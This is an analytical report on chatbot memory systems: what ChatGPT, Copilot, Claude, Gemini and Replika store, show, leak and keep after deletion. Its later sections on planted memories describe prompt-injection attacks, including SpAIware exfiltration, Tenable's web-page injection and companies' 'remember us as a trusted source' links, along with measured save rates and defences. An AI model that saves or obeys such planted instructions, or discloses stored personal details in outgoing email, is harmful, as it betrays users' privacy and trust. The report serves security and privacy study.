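Many entries in Willison's profile included supporting evidence and dates. The pelican entry cited conversations from June to October 2024 about migration patterns, jokes and fictional scenarios. Willison had worried that asking ChatGPT to pretend to be a Russian walrus might affect everything afterwards, but the profile mentioned a Russian-accented walrus only as an example of the entertaining personas he requested. He thought the model had shown good taste in what it kept.

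The usage data included quality ratings for some of Willison's messages. Of his last 121 messages, 30 (25%) counted as "good interaction quality" and nine (7%) as "bad". The other 82 had no rating in the printout. Willison doesn't know what made a message good or bad, and OpenAI's current help page doesn't mention such ratings. They could describe how well ChatGPT had answered or how Willison had behaved. He had never supplied this information and could not have found it in his settings.

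The model produced these printouts by copying its own context, and it can make mistakes when copying. One line listed Willison as active on two days within a one-day period. Embrace The Red reports 14 insights for Rehberger's main account in one place and 12 in another. The matching headings in the two posts are also weak evidence, because Willison's prompt supplied them. The contents are more convincing, because ChatGPT could hardly have guessed the software version on Willison's phone, and for a newer account of Rehberger's it wrote only "Nothing yet." under the insights. OpenAI later confirmed the main point, that a background process had been creating memories from old chats since April 2025.

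Willison discovered the profile's influence by accident. He uploaded a photo of his dog and asked ChatGPT to dress her in a pelican costume, and the resulting picture included a large "Half Moon Bay" sign in the background. ChatGPT's explanation was that the sign suited the setting and that he had mentioned the town before. He also had to repeat an experiment testing whether a model could work out where a photo was taken, because the model already had his location. With the older list of saved memories, he could have read the entry about his town and deleted it.

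The prompt may not have worked for long. In the comments on Schneier on Security's *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, one reader reported in June 2025 that ChatGPT already refused it. In July, another quoted a refusal in which ChatGPT described the sections as internal notes. A third got a profile in early July, with one conversation misdated by a year. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that the only way to read the profile was becoming less reliable while the profile remained in use.

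### A summary that OpenAI calls incomplete

OpenAI says on its help page that the summary users of ChatGPT's newer memory system can read in their settings does not include everything ChatGPT remembers. It may leave out less relevant details, details "unsuitable for the summary", and details from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually.

OpenAI does not define "unsuitable". The word could refer to passwords, which users would not want displayed. It could also refer to health or sexuality, in which case the summary would leave out information that users have the most reason to check.

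ChatGPT can also list the sources it drew on below an answer, such as an old chat, a saved memory or an email. This helps when an answer contains something unexpected, like the Half Moon Bay sign. But OpenAI warns that this list may not show every factor either. The list also appears only after ChatGPT has used the information.

ChatGPT's memory controls have similar limits. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but leaves the original source in place. "Delete and turn off memory" deletes the information shown in the summary, but OpenAI doesn't explain what happens to remembered details the summary left out. Even with memory off, ChatGPT may use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

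An incomplete summary matters most for inferred memories. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that a user can quickly spot and delete a wrong fact they stated themselves, but a wrong assumption is harder to see. For example, a user who once researched bankruptcy for a friend would have no reason to look for a note about their own debts.

### What "20%" means

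Jarin and colleagues deleted the invented users' chats but left saved memory in place, then compared the five assistants' visible memory with what they could get by questioning the assistants. The table gives the number of attributes out of 83 after ordinary conversation. Some counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Assistant | On the settings page | From a general question | From specific questions | Stored (any of the three) | Share of stored attributes on the page |
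|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 | 49% |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 | 65% |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 | 81% |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 | 0% |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 | 0% |

The paper's abstract gives the shortfall in visible memory as "around 20% on average", measured in percentage points. This does not mean that the settings pages show four-fifths of what the assistants store. In ChatGPT, specific questions revealed 71.1% of the 83 attributes, while the settings page showed 39.8%, a gap of 31.3 points. The average gap across the five assistants was 21.2 points.

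The percentages are shares of all 83 attributes, including those an assistant never stored, so an assistant that stores little can't have a large gap. Gemini's page showed none of the 28 attributes it had stored, yet its gap was only 30.1 points.

ChatGPT's memory page showed about half of the attributes that the researchers counted as stored. Of the 83 attributes, they counted 80.7% as stored, and the page showed 39.8%. Across all five assistants, the pages showed 86 of 203 stored attributes, or 42%.

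Claude's gap of zero understates what its memory page leaves out. The page and Claude's answers to specific questions each revealed 21 attributes, but the researchers counted 26 as stored, so five were missing from the page.

When the page left out an attribute, ChatGPT could have inferred it from a visible note, or taken it from the background profile or from deleted chats that OpenAI had not finished removing. The omission therefore doesn't show that the attribute was in a hidden file. The background profile is a strong candidate, because ChatGPT had kept one for free accounts for a year and the older settings did not display it. The tests probably used those settings, so the figure of one-half doesn't measure how complete the new summary is.

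Copilot's settings page was empty after ordinary conversation but showed 33 attributes after the invented users pasted in text containing words such as "remember". The page therefore worked, but it seems to have displayed mainly what Copilot treated as requests to remember something. Copilot kept what it had picked up from ordinary conversation somewhere else. Gemini's page stayed empty in both cases.

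### Details that appeared only under some questions

Asking a general question does little to make up for an incomplete settings page. ChatGPT's general answer revealed fewer attributes than its settings page, and less than half as many as its answers to specific questions. Of the three assistants with anything on their settings page, only Replika revealed more in its general answer than on the page.

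The assistants revealed some details only when the researchers did not ask for them directly. With all chats and memories still in place, Replika did not give the user's legal name in answer to a direct question, but it did three times in four when the prompt was urgent or described a scenario in which the user needed it. Copilot disclosed the user's age only while helping with a task. Across the assistants, requests for help with a task revealed more health details and preferences than direct questions did.

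Part of the reason is that the assistants sometimes refuse, citing privacy or safety. Gemini did so in 27.5% of its replies to the indirect prompts, and Replika in 2.5%. These refusals were most common for identifiers such as passport numbers (31.3%) and rare for preferences (4.8%). A refusal may protect the user if someone else is at the keyboard, but it also makes it harder for the user to find out what the assistant has stored.

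### Stored details in an outgoing email

Jarin and colleagues also tested whether remembered details could reach another person. They gave Gemini access to email, using accounts where the text had been pasted and all chats and memories were intact. They counted a detail as leaked if it appeared in a delivered email but not in the conversation that produced the email.

Gemini leaked 59 of the 83 attributes at least once, and 31.9% of its responses leaked the attribute in question. The emails included the user's home address and mother's maiden name. Other emails described emergency surgery after a miscarriage, heavy drinking with blackouts, and a family that had disinherited the user for coming out as gay. Gemini protected identifiers better, leaking 10% of them.

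Much of the leaked information probably came from old chats. After the researchers deleted the chats on the pasted-text accounts, they could find only 37 attributes in Gemini's memory, so at least 22 of the 59 leaked attributes were not among them.

The test shows that such leaks can happen but doesn't measure how often. The researchers wrote the prompts to bring out stored details, and most people don't ask an assistant to write emails that call for their blood type. The other four assistants did not send emails on their own in the tests, so the result is not evidence that Gemini would protect memory less well than they would with the same access.

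### What the assistants recalled after deletion

In the last stage, Jarin and colleagues deleted saved memories as well as chats, waited 48 hours and asked the same questions again. The table shows the share of direct questions that each assistant answered correctly. The "before" figures are for the stage when the researchers had deleted the chats but not the saved memories. Replika's two "before" figures are calculated from averages.

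| Assistant | Ordinary conversation, before | Ordinary conversation, after | Pasted text, before | Pasted text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Replika | About 26% | 13.4% | About 21% | 17.8% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

These are shares of answers, not of attributes.

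The surviving details were often sensitive. ChatGPT could still describe the user's drug use and experience of harassment. Copilot recalled names, a diet and a job promotion. Replika correctly answered about 69% of the mental health questions and also recalled self-harm. On average across the assistants, life events survived best after ordinary conversation, at 20%, followed by locations and distressing events at 17.5% each.

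The paper concludes that all five assistants leaked something after deletion, but the evidence is thin for Claude and Gemini after ordinary conversation. If the researchers asked all 83 questions three times for each of the two personas, Claude's 0.6% would be three correct answers out of 498. GPT-4.1, which graded the answers, disagreed with the human labels about 1% of the time, so those three could be grading errors. Gemini answered no direct questions correctly and reached 2.9% only with the indirect prompts.

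The rates after pasted text are too high to dismiss in this way. But Gemini's option to delete all memories was unavailable during the study, so the 7.9% doesn't measure how well that option works. A user without it would have had no better way to delete their memories.

Replika's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. The paper describes how the researchers deleted chats and memories in the other four assistants but gives no steps for Replika, so it's unclear whether Replika kept details after a thorough deletion or the deletion missed something.

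### Copilot as a test of the explanations

An assistant that still answers correctly after deletion may have kept the data, may not have finished deleting it, or may be guessing. The controls available to the user may also not cover that data. Copilot's results help most in separating these explanations, because deletion changed almost nothing in one condition and removed nearly everything in the other.

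After ordinary conversation, full deletion lowered Copilot's scores only slightly, from 24.8% to 23.8% on direct questions (about five answers in 498) and from 14.5% to 13.7% on indirect prompts. After pasted text, full deletion lowered the score on direct questions from 33.3% to 1.9%.

The fall to 1.9% nearly rules out guessing. Both conditions used the same two personas, so their blood types and birthplaces were no easier to guess after ordinary conversation. If guessing had produced the 23.8% rate, it should have produced a similar rate in the other condition. Guessing therefore explains about two of the 23.8 percentage points, unless Microsoft made Copilot much more or less willing to guess in the time between the tests.

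Slow deletion explains the surviving data less well than it first appears to. Copilot lost almost everything within 48 hours in the accounts where text had been pasted. For this explanation to hold, Microsoft's systems would have had to take much longer to delete data from the other accounts.

A missing control explains more. Copilot's settings page was empty after ordinary conversation, so "delete all" may have had nothing to delete and left whatever Copilot was using in place. After pasted text, the page listed 33 attributes, and deleting them worked. But specific questions had revealed 48 attributes on those accounts. At least 15 of them were not on the page, and nearly all of the unlisted ones disappeared too, which a missing control does not explain.

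A single failure could also explain the numbers: the deletion may never have gone through on the accounts used for ordinary conversation, because of a fault at Microsoft or a mistake by the researchers. Repeating the test on new accounts would show whether the result came from such a failure or from Copilot's design. Either way, Copilot almost certainly still had access to the facts two days after the researchers tried to delete them.

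ChatGPT's results don't allow the same comparison, because it kept answering more than a quarter of the direct questions correctly in both conditions. Deletion did remove some information, since ChatGPT's score on the indirect prompts fell from 18.2% to 6.4% after ordinary conversation. The background profile could account for much of what was left. The researchers deleted the chats and the saved memories, but they don't mention turning off "Reference chat history", the setting that controls what ChatGPT remembers from old chats. OpenAI says that turning it off schedules that information for deletion within 30 days.

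According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The company may keep the chat longer for security or legal reasons, or if it has already separated the chat from the user's identity. It may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

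These periods don't fully explain ChatGPT's answers. A company can keep a copy in a log without giving the model access to it, and the test measured what the model could still use. OpenAI doesn't say how long a deletion takes to reach ChatGPT's memory. Asking the same questions after 31 days would be a much better test of permanent retention than asking after two days.

The questioning may have raised the scores. Each correct answer about a drug habit left a new chat that mentioned the habit, and ChatGPT could have drawn on that chat when the researchers asked again. One surviving trace could therefore have led to several correct answers, although ChatGPT would still have needed that trace to get the first one right.

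### Why deleting a chat can leave the memory behind

Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT about a miscarriage while asking for help with a letter to her employer, and ChatGPT saves a note about it. Deleting the chat doesn't remove the note, because OpenAI stores saved memories separately from chats. If she deletes only the note, the background profile can still draw on the chat.

She has to delete both to remove the information. OpenAI also tells users to check the memory summary, archived chats, files in ChatGPT's library and connected apps such as email. If she had saved the finished letter to the library, deleting the chat would not delete the letter. The mention of archived chats is a change from Willison's advice in 2025, when he understood that archiving a silly conversation would stop it from influencing later ones.

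Turning off ChatGPT's memory does not delete old chats, and if the user turns memory on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from them.

Anthropic recently changed what happens to Claude's memory when a user deletes a conversation. In the older system, Anthropic removes the deleted conversation from Claude's summary of the user within 24 hours. In the current system, the topics Claude saved from that conversation remain. To remove them, the user has to open the settings and delete each topic, or reset the whole memory.

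Under the old rule, deleting a year of chats also deleted the preferences Claude had learned from them. The new rule keeps those preferences, but it can also keep a detail the user was trying to get rid of. Claude's current default of not saving sensitive topics reduces that risk, but a user may be just as eager to delete something that isn't treated as sensitive, such as a former employer's name, as to delete a diagnosis.

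The rule that applied to Claude during the audit in June and July 2026 is uncertain. Jarin and colleagues deleted Claude's entries through "manage memory", the name of a window in the older system. But after deleting the chats, they found 21 attributes still on Claude's settings page, as expected under the current rule. Both observations could fit the older system if they checked less than 24 hours after the deletion.

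Microsoft lets users of the consumer version of Copilot delete all its memories at once, but this does not delete their conversation history, which it otherwise keeps for 18 months. Microsoft suggests that users check any change by asking Copilot, "What do you know about me?" When Jarin and colleagues asked a similar question before the full deletion, Copilot revealed 15 of the 33 attributes they had found. Even after a reassuring answer, it is therefore worth asking about the particular detail the user wanted to delete.

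## Instructions that stay in memory across sessions

A standing instruction is a memory about how the assistant should behave in later conversations. A fact about the user, such as "User is vegetarian," matters mainly when the conversation turns to food, but an instruction such as "User wants concise replies" applies to any subject. It can shorten an answer about tax or a drug interaction months after the user wanted one short email.

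Descriptions and instructions overlap. OpenAI counts three things as preferences: instructions about how ChatGPT should respond, personal constraints such as being vegetarian, and facts that make some answers more relevant, such as living near San Francisco. Descriptions can also affect responses in unwanted ways, as when a Half Moon Bay sign appeared in Willison's picture. Axios quotes him complaining that he didn't want his fondness for dogs in pelican costumes to affect prompts about actual work.

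### How far an instruction reaches

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how often models apply a stored preference where it doesn't belong. They gave ten models the memories of ten invented users. Each user had about 150 memories, including five preferences for replies, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname. The models then wrote formal messages to people such as a tax official or a bank loan officer. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited each message, so that bold type might be acceptable in a letter to the tax office, for example, but jokes would not.

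| Model | Applied suitable preferences | Applied unsuitable preferences | Applied unsuitable preferences when told to be selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 61% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 53% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% | 22% |

Gemini 3 Pro hardly distinguished between the two. In the published examples, models joked about a tenant's rental history and introduced a customer to an insurance agent as "Rambo". Telling the models to be selective helped a lot, but lowered their use of suitable preferences by less than four percentage points. Much of the problem therefore seems to depend on how a developer tells the model to use its memory.

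Yoon and colleagues chose preferences that were clearly wrong for some messages, so these rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary users. A preference for concise replies is less embarrassing than a joke in a message to a landlord, but its effects are harder to notice because the user can't see what a shorter answer left out, such as a warning.

Instructions about a particular subject affect fewer conversations. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) put false memories about users into models' contexts and then held new conversations. Depending on the model, the memories affected 42% to 85% of conversations on related subjects, but only 0% to 6% of those on unrelated ones. A note favouring a brand of drink will probably have no effect until the user asks about drinks.

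An assistant may also store an instruction without the condition that made it sensible. For example, it may save "keep it short, I'm on my phone" as "User wants concise replies". *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for the security of agents' memory, classes this as a scope failure, meaning that the rule may have been correct originally but the agent applies it outside its original limits.

### Who gave the instruction

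Users give some standing instructions themselves, and the system derives others from their behaviour. ChatGPT's early background profile had a section for the derived ones, which it described as "assumed user preferences". Embrace The Red found 15 entries there for Rehberger's main account. One entry recorded that he preferred structured formats such as XML and JSON, because he had often asked for them. He tests the security of AI systems, so he may have wanted those formats only for experiments.

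An instruction can also come from outside text, such as a web page or a document. A planted memory is an entry that the assistant saves because of text someone else wrote. The pasted-text test by Jarin and colleagues was different because its text held only the user's own details. Microsoft (2026) found companies using web links to ask assistants to remember the companies favourably.

The wording of a memory entry often doesn't reveal how it got there. "User prefers Brand X" reads the same whether the user said so, ChatGPT guessed it from a shopping list, or the maker of Brand X arranged for it to be saved.

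### Three entries under audit

| Entry | Who wrote it? | Does the user know? | Likely effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User wants concise replies | ChatGPT, from a request or from behaviour | Perhaps, if they saw a notice or checked the settings | Longer answers on most subjects |
| Don't bring up Stan again | The user, perhaps reworded by ChatGPT | They know they asked, but perhaps not that ChatGPT saved it | Stan may reappear in some answers |
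| Treat a named company as a trusted source | The company | Probably not | Fewer mentions of the company in its own field |

Garimella quotes an entry much like the first one as typical of the harmless majority. An auditor would check the user's preceding message to see who initiated the entry. If the user wrote "keep your replies short from now on", they asked for a lasting instruction. If they wrote "shorter, please" about one cover letter, ChatGPT turned a single request into a general rule.

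The entry about Stan is OpenAI's example of an instruction. OpenAI doesn't explain who Stan is, but suppose he is the user's former boyfriend. ChatGPT has to store his name to keep him out of its answers. If she deletes the instruction but leaves other memories about him, he may reappear in suggestions for a birthday party. If she deletes only the other memories, the instruction may be the last record of him. The instruction could also interfere when she needs help with an email to a new colleague called Stan.

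In the third case, the assistant receives the company's request as if the user had typed it. A donated file would presumably show it as the user's own message, so Dash and colleagues' trigger-word search would count it as the user's request. The search would do the same with the reminder in the clinic's pasted email. It would count the instruction about Stan as ChatGPT's initiative, because "don't bring up" isn't one of its trigger phrases.

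### Removing an entry and comparing the answers

The direct way to measure an entry's influence is to ask the same questions with and without it. OpenAI has published such comparisons for ChatGPT's whole memory. In one, ChatGPT recommended a flash trigger for the user's own underwater camera when it had memory, and gave a general shopping list when it didn't. The comparison shows that memory can help, but not which entry made the difference. Garimella proposes giving ChatGPT controlled memory profiles and measuring how its answers change, though he has not run the experiment.

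To test the trusted-source entry, a researcher could set up two accounts with the same memories, except that only one contains the entry. The researcher would ask each question in a new conversation, and the scorer would not know which account each answer came from. Only some of the questions should concern the company's field. Testing the instruction about Stan would require questions that might naturally bring him up, because an auditor who asked only about Python would wrongly conclude that the instruction did nothing.

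The researcher would need many answers from each account, because assistants vary their answers even when nothing has changed. If the company appeared in 20% of answers without the entry and 50% with it, about 40 answers from each account would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Deleting an entry from a real user's account is a weaker test, because the background profile may contain the same preference and the old chats may still be available. If the answers stay the same, the entry may have had no influence, or ChatGPT may have got the same instruction from somewhere else. *PairPref* (2026) tests a related question. It keeps the memories and the request fixed and changes the situation, to see whether a model sets a preference aside when it should.

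### Planted memories in ChatGPT

Soon after OpenAI launched saved memories in 2024, Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* examined whether outside content from connected apps, uploaded documents or web browsing could make ChatGPT remember false information or instructions. In May 2024, Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI, which closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern.

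In June, Rehberger sent OpenAI a more serious demonstration, which he later described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. A planted instruction made ChatGPT's Mac app send the user's messages and its own replies to an outside server. Because the instruction was in memory, the app kept sending them in new conversations after the user had left the page that planted it. OpenAI blocked this leak in September 2024, but web pages and documents could still plant memories, as Rehberger wrote in 2025.

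The security company Tenable found that a web page could get ChatGPT to save or reveal memories, even though ChatGPT read web pages through a second model that had no access to the user's memories. Tenable contacted OpenAI in December 2024, but OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable published its advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*.

Both cases are demonstrations by security researchers. They show what was possible in ChatGPT at the time, but not that anyone had done it to ordinary users.

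### Companies asking to be remembered

Microsoft's report of February 2026 provides evidence of real attempts. Its security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies that tried to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. (The report's summary gives slightly different figures, "over 50" prompts and 14 industries.)

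The links typically sat behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website. Clicking the button opened an assistant with a request, written by the company, to provide a summary and to remember the company as a trusted or authoritative source. Some requests included whole passages of marketing copy. Every case involved a real business, and one sold security products. Free software for making such buttons was already available, marketed as a way to make AI more likely to cite a site.

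The 50 prompts are attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether any recommendation changed. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier behaviour in Copilot. Its examples of harm, such as a business owner losing the company's reserves on cryptocurrency, are hypothetical.

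The figure also doesn't measure how widespread the practice is. Each prompt counts once, no matter how many pages it appears on, and the researchers would have missed any link that wasn't in the email traffic they reviewed.

Microsoft overstates the case when it calls the manipulation "invisible", because the planted entry appeared in the assistant's list of stored memories in its own demonstration. In the pasted-text test by Jarin and colleagues, Copilot's settings page also listed many of the details it had saved. A user who checks that page may well find a planted entry, but someone who just clicked to get a summary has little reason to check.

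### How often models save and follow planted memories

Pulipaka and colleagues tested both steps in six models. They hid requests to save a false memory in 700 documents, including news articles, legal filings and code. The simpler version put the request in a fake user review, and the stronger version used wording that an automated search had repeatedly improved. The table covers tests in which the model itself was in charge of saving memories, using the 500 documents whose false memories concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, or how the assistant should behave. The last column gives the false memory's effect once it was in the model's context.

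| Model | Saved from fake review | Saved from improved wording | Affected related conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 99.8% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 99% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 64% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 89% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 63% | 95% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79% | 96% | 85% |

The GPT models nearly always ignored the fake review but nearly always saved the improved version, so a test with crude wording could make them look much safer than they are. Claude saved the fewest false memories. With the improved wording, its rate of saving them fell to 6.5% for memories meant to change how an assistant handles files or uses tools, while GPT-5.5's was still 91.5%. But once a false memory was in its context, Claude was more likely than the GPT models to act on it.

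GPT-5.5 saved far fewer of the false memories when Pulipaka and colleagues presented documents and memory tools to it in the style of Claude or Gemini, so the rates depend on more than the model. The rates also include false memories that were not standing instructions.

They also took 25 cases that had already worked in the earlier tests and tried them by hand on the live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. These results show that the problem exists in the products people use, but 96% is not the overall success rate because the test only included cases that had worked before.

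In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested what happens once an instruction is in the memory of Claude Code and Codex, coding agents that can keep their memory in text files on the user's computer. They added a rule to one file to always recommend an Amex credit card, then asked the agent how to manage everyday spending. GPT-5.5 recommended the card in all ten trials, GPT-5.2 in four, Claude Haiku 4.5 in one and Claude Opus 4.7 in none.

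With only ten trials, even Opus's zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%. The published tables also don't include results for the same question without the rule, so the models might have made an occasional recommendation anyway, though this can't plausibly explain GPT-5.5's ten out of ten. Another file instructed the agent to stay neutral about brands, a clue that many real users' memories would lack. Both Claude models pointed out that this contradicted the rule.

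A model can ignore a planted rule without removing it from memory. In a longer, three-session test, Opus never recommended the card but left the rule in place nine times out of ten. In one published reply, it warned the user and asked whether to delete the lines. Leaving the rule in place respects the user's control over the file, but a less resistant model might follow it later. Haiku removed the rule four times out of ten, which protects later sessions but could also delete an instruction the user wanted. Someone who works for a card company, for example, might have a good reason to keep such a rule.

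Gadgil and colleagues rarely got outside text to change the agents' memory files, which seems to conflict with the high rates in *Hidden in Memory*. But they tried this only in an early exploration, while Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find wording that worked. The two teams also tested different kinds of memory. The results for coding agents are therefore weak evidence about how easily outside text can plant a memory in ChatGPT.

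### How common standing instructions are

Nobody has measured how many standing instructions real users have in their memory stores. Dash and colleagues didn't count them separately, and most would probably fall under the study's broad "desire" category, along with goals and tastes. None of the nine labels Garimella describes is specific to instructions either.

Both teams could get a count from their existing data. They would need to label whether each entry tells ChatGPT how to behave, then read the preceding messages to see where the instruction came from. They could also look for entries that praise a company.

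### Defences

Microsoft lists four defences for its AI services: filters that block known patterns, separation of the user's instructions from outside content, controls for viewing and deleting memories, and monitoring for new attacks. It gives no success rates. OpenAI prevents ChatGPT from reading or writing memories while it acts for the user in a web browser, according to the help page that Willison quotes.

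Pulipaka and colleagues tested defences similar to some of these. A plain instruction not to save memories from outside content stopped Gemini from saving any false memories, but GPT-5.5 still saved 95% of them. A more carefully developed instruction reduced GPT-5.5's rate to 1%, or 15% against an attack adapted to it. Marking outside text as untrusted reduced the rate to 5% for GPT-5.5 but only to 70% for GPT-5.4. With the added instructions, the models still saved what users directly asked them to remember.

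Separating outside content from the user's instructions would do little against the links in Microsoft's report, because the company's request arrives as the user's own message. A filter might catch familiar phrases such as "trusted source", but companies can reword them.

Asking the user before saving an instruction would address the problem more directly. Gadgil and colleagues recommend explicit review for changes to the most influential memory files. A chat assistant could similarly ask, "Always treat this company as a trusted source?" Someone who had wanted only a summary could then refuse. Each question would interrupt the user, and how often this happened would depend on how many standing instructions assistants save.

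## OpenAI's rules on sensitive memories compared with the findings

From February 2024 until at least January 2026, OpenAI told users that it was steering or training ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless they asked it to. The company has since removed that statement from its main help page on memory. Nearly all the entries in the two donation studies date from when the statement was still in place. Jarin and colleagues ran their tests with invented users after the removal.

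### How the wording changed

OpenAI announced memory for ChatGPT on 13 February 2024. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), it said it was taking steps to "steer ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details", unless the user explicitly asked. Joanne Jang, an OpenAI product lead, made a firmer claim about a narrower set of data. She said OpenAI had designed the feature to refuse to save things like passwords and passport numbers, according to *ChatGPT is going to start remembering personal details about you now* (Metz, 2024).

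By early December 2025, OpenAI had slightly strengthened its statement about health. It said in its *Memory FAQ* that it had "trained ChatGPT not to proactively remember sensitive information" unless asked. It added that it was still improving how the model handled such information, and advised users not to enter anything they wouldn't want remembered. Screenshots by Dash and colleagues show that the claim about training was still in the FAQ on 23 January 2026.

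OpenAI had replaced the earlier wording by June, when Garimella described the new wording in his post. The screenshots on the current help page date from 4 June 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing its new memory system, so the company may have rewritten the text for that launch. Its launch announcement doesn't mention sensitive information.

The October 2026 version of the help page reads, "Sensitive information can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT." OpenAI advises people to review their settings and use a non-personalized temporary chat for anything they want kept out of memory. The new sentence only warns users what may happen, so no audit result could contradict it, whereas the old one described what OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to do.

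A September 2026 copy of *Your Year with ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page about an end-of-year summary, still includes the old claim that ChatGPT "is trained not to proactively remember sensitive information". OpenAI had updated that page 11 days earlier. OpenAI may have overlooked the sentence, but a user who reads both pages can't tell whether the company changed ChatGPT's training or only how it describes that training.

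### The memory tool's instructions

OpenAI has not published its instructions for the memory tool. Outsiders know about them from users who got ChatGPT to print its system prompt.

*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) quotes the earliest instructions, a short description of the bio tool that explains how to save information but doesn't list sensitive subjects. OpenAI may have relied on training alone to handle those subjects at that stage.

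By August 2025 there was a detailed list. In DEJAN's *GPT-5 System Prompt*, a printout dated 7 August, the instructions tell the model never to store the following unless the user clearly requests it:

- race, ethnicity or religion
- specific details of a criminal record
- a street address or coordinates
- trade union membership
- political affiliation or strong political views
- health information, including diagnoses, mental health and sex life
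- an explicit label such as "User is LGBTQ+"

Zei33's *ChatGPT 5 System Prompt A* contains a printout dated 27 September 2025 with the same list in almost the same words, so ChatGPT is unlikely to have made the list up.

A large exception to the list lets ChatGPT store sensitive information if the entry doesn't state the trait outright. Two approved examples are that the user often engages with LGBTQ+ advocacy content and that the user is an international student from Taiwan. Because the GDPR's special categories also cover data that reveal a trait indirectly, an entry could follow OpenAI's rule and still count as special-category data.

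Another part of the instructions encourages the model to save lasting facts. In the August version, it should consider saving any fact that will probably stay true for months or years. In the September version, it should "always" save such a fact if it will also change later answers. Coeliac disease meets both conditions, since it is lifelong and affects every recipe, but it is also a diagnosis. The "never" rule presumably takes priority. Or the model might compromise by saving "User avoids gluten", which doesn't name the illness but reveals nearly as much.

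These instructions cover only the bio tool. OpenAI hasn't published the rules for the background process that writes the chat-history profile either.

### Separate rules for health features and hospitals

ChatGPT Health is a part of ChatGPT with its own memory, where users can link medical records, test results, prescriptions and Apple Health data. According to OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), ChatGPT Health can draw on memories from the user's main account, depending on the settings, but the main account can't read memories made in ChatGPT Health. If a man discusses his antidepressants in ChatGPT Health, ChatGPT shouldn't bring them up when he later asks for help with a job application. But if he mentions them in an ordinary chat and ChatGPT saves the fact, both parts can use it.

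Connect Health, a related feature, doesn't have this separation. Conversations that use it follow the main account's memory settings, so if a user with memory on asks about a linked blood test, ChatGPT could remember the result in unrelated chats. OpenAI doesn't say in the notice whether it filters health details out of those memories. The two features sound alike, so users could easily assume that both keep health information separate.

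By default, OpenAI doesn't use conversations from either feature to train its main models. In ordinary personal accounts, it may use chats and memories for training if the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. Only some users have access to the health features, so many people still have to discuss their health in ordinary chats.

OpenAI leaves improved memory, its name for the 2026 system built on the background profile, off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise accounts with a regulated workspace, because its business associate agreement doesn't cover the feature. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, generally requires a hospital to sign such an agreement with any contractor that handles patients' health information. Administrators can make improved memory available, but OpenAI warns that staff should not enter patients' information while using it, even with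 memory limited to a single project.

OpenAI doesn't explain why the agreement leaves the feature out. A likely reason is that improved memory draws on past chats, so a detail about one patient could turn up in a doctor's conversation about another. HIPAA doesn't normally apply to what people tell a consumer chatbot about themselves, so it gives OpenAI no similar reason to turn the feature off in personal accounts.

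### The rules and the entries, category by category

The table compares the 2025 instructions with what the audits found in ChatGPT. Some counts are calculated from published percentages.

| Subject | Instruction when the user hasn't asked | Found in real users' entries | Invented users, June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Never store | About 92 of 2,050 entries (Dash and colleagues); 23 medical records in 12,112 (Garimella) | 10 of 11 attributes stored |
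| Sexual orientation | Never state outright | About 15 of 2,050 | Sexual preferences stored after pasted text |
| Sex life | Never store | About 12 of 2,050 | No separate result |
| Politics | Never store | About 3 of 2,050 | Orientation stored after pasted text |
| Religion | Never store | About 2 of 2,050 | No separate result |
| Union membership | Never store | No separate result | Stored |
| Street address | Never store | 29 postcodes or addresses in 12,112 | 3 of 4 location attributes stored |
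| Passwords | Not on the list, though Jang said memory would refuse them | Two sets of credentials in 12,112 | No separate result |

Health stands out in the donated entries, partly because people discuss it with ChatGPT far more often than they discuss their union membership. Religion and politics are rare. That could mean the instructions worked or that few users raised those subjects. Neither donation study counted how often users raised them.

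The results for passwords and identity numbers fit Jang's claim fairly well. Garimella found only two credentials, and most of the attributes that ChatGPT didn't store for the invented users were identifiers or demographic details. One of the credentials was a project token, and the August instructions also prohibit storing machine-generated IDs that could indirectly identify a user. The September version doesn't include that line.

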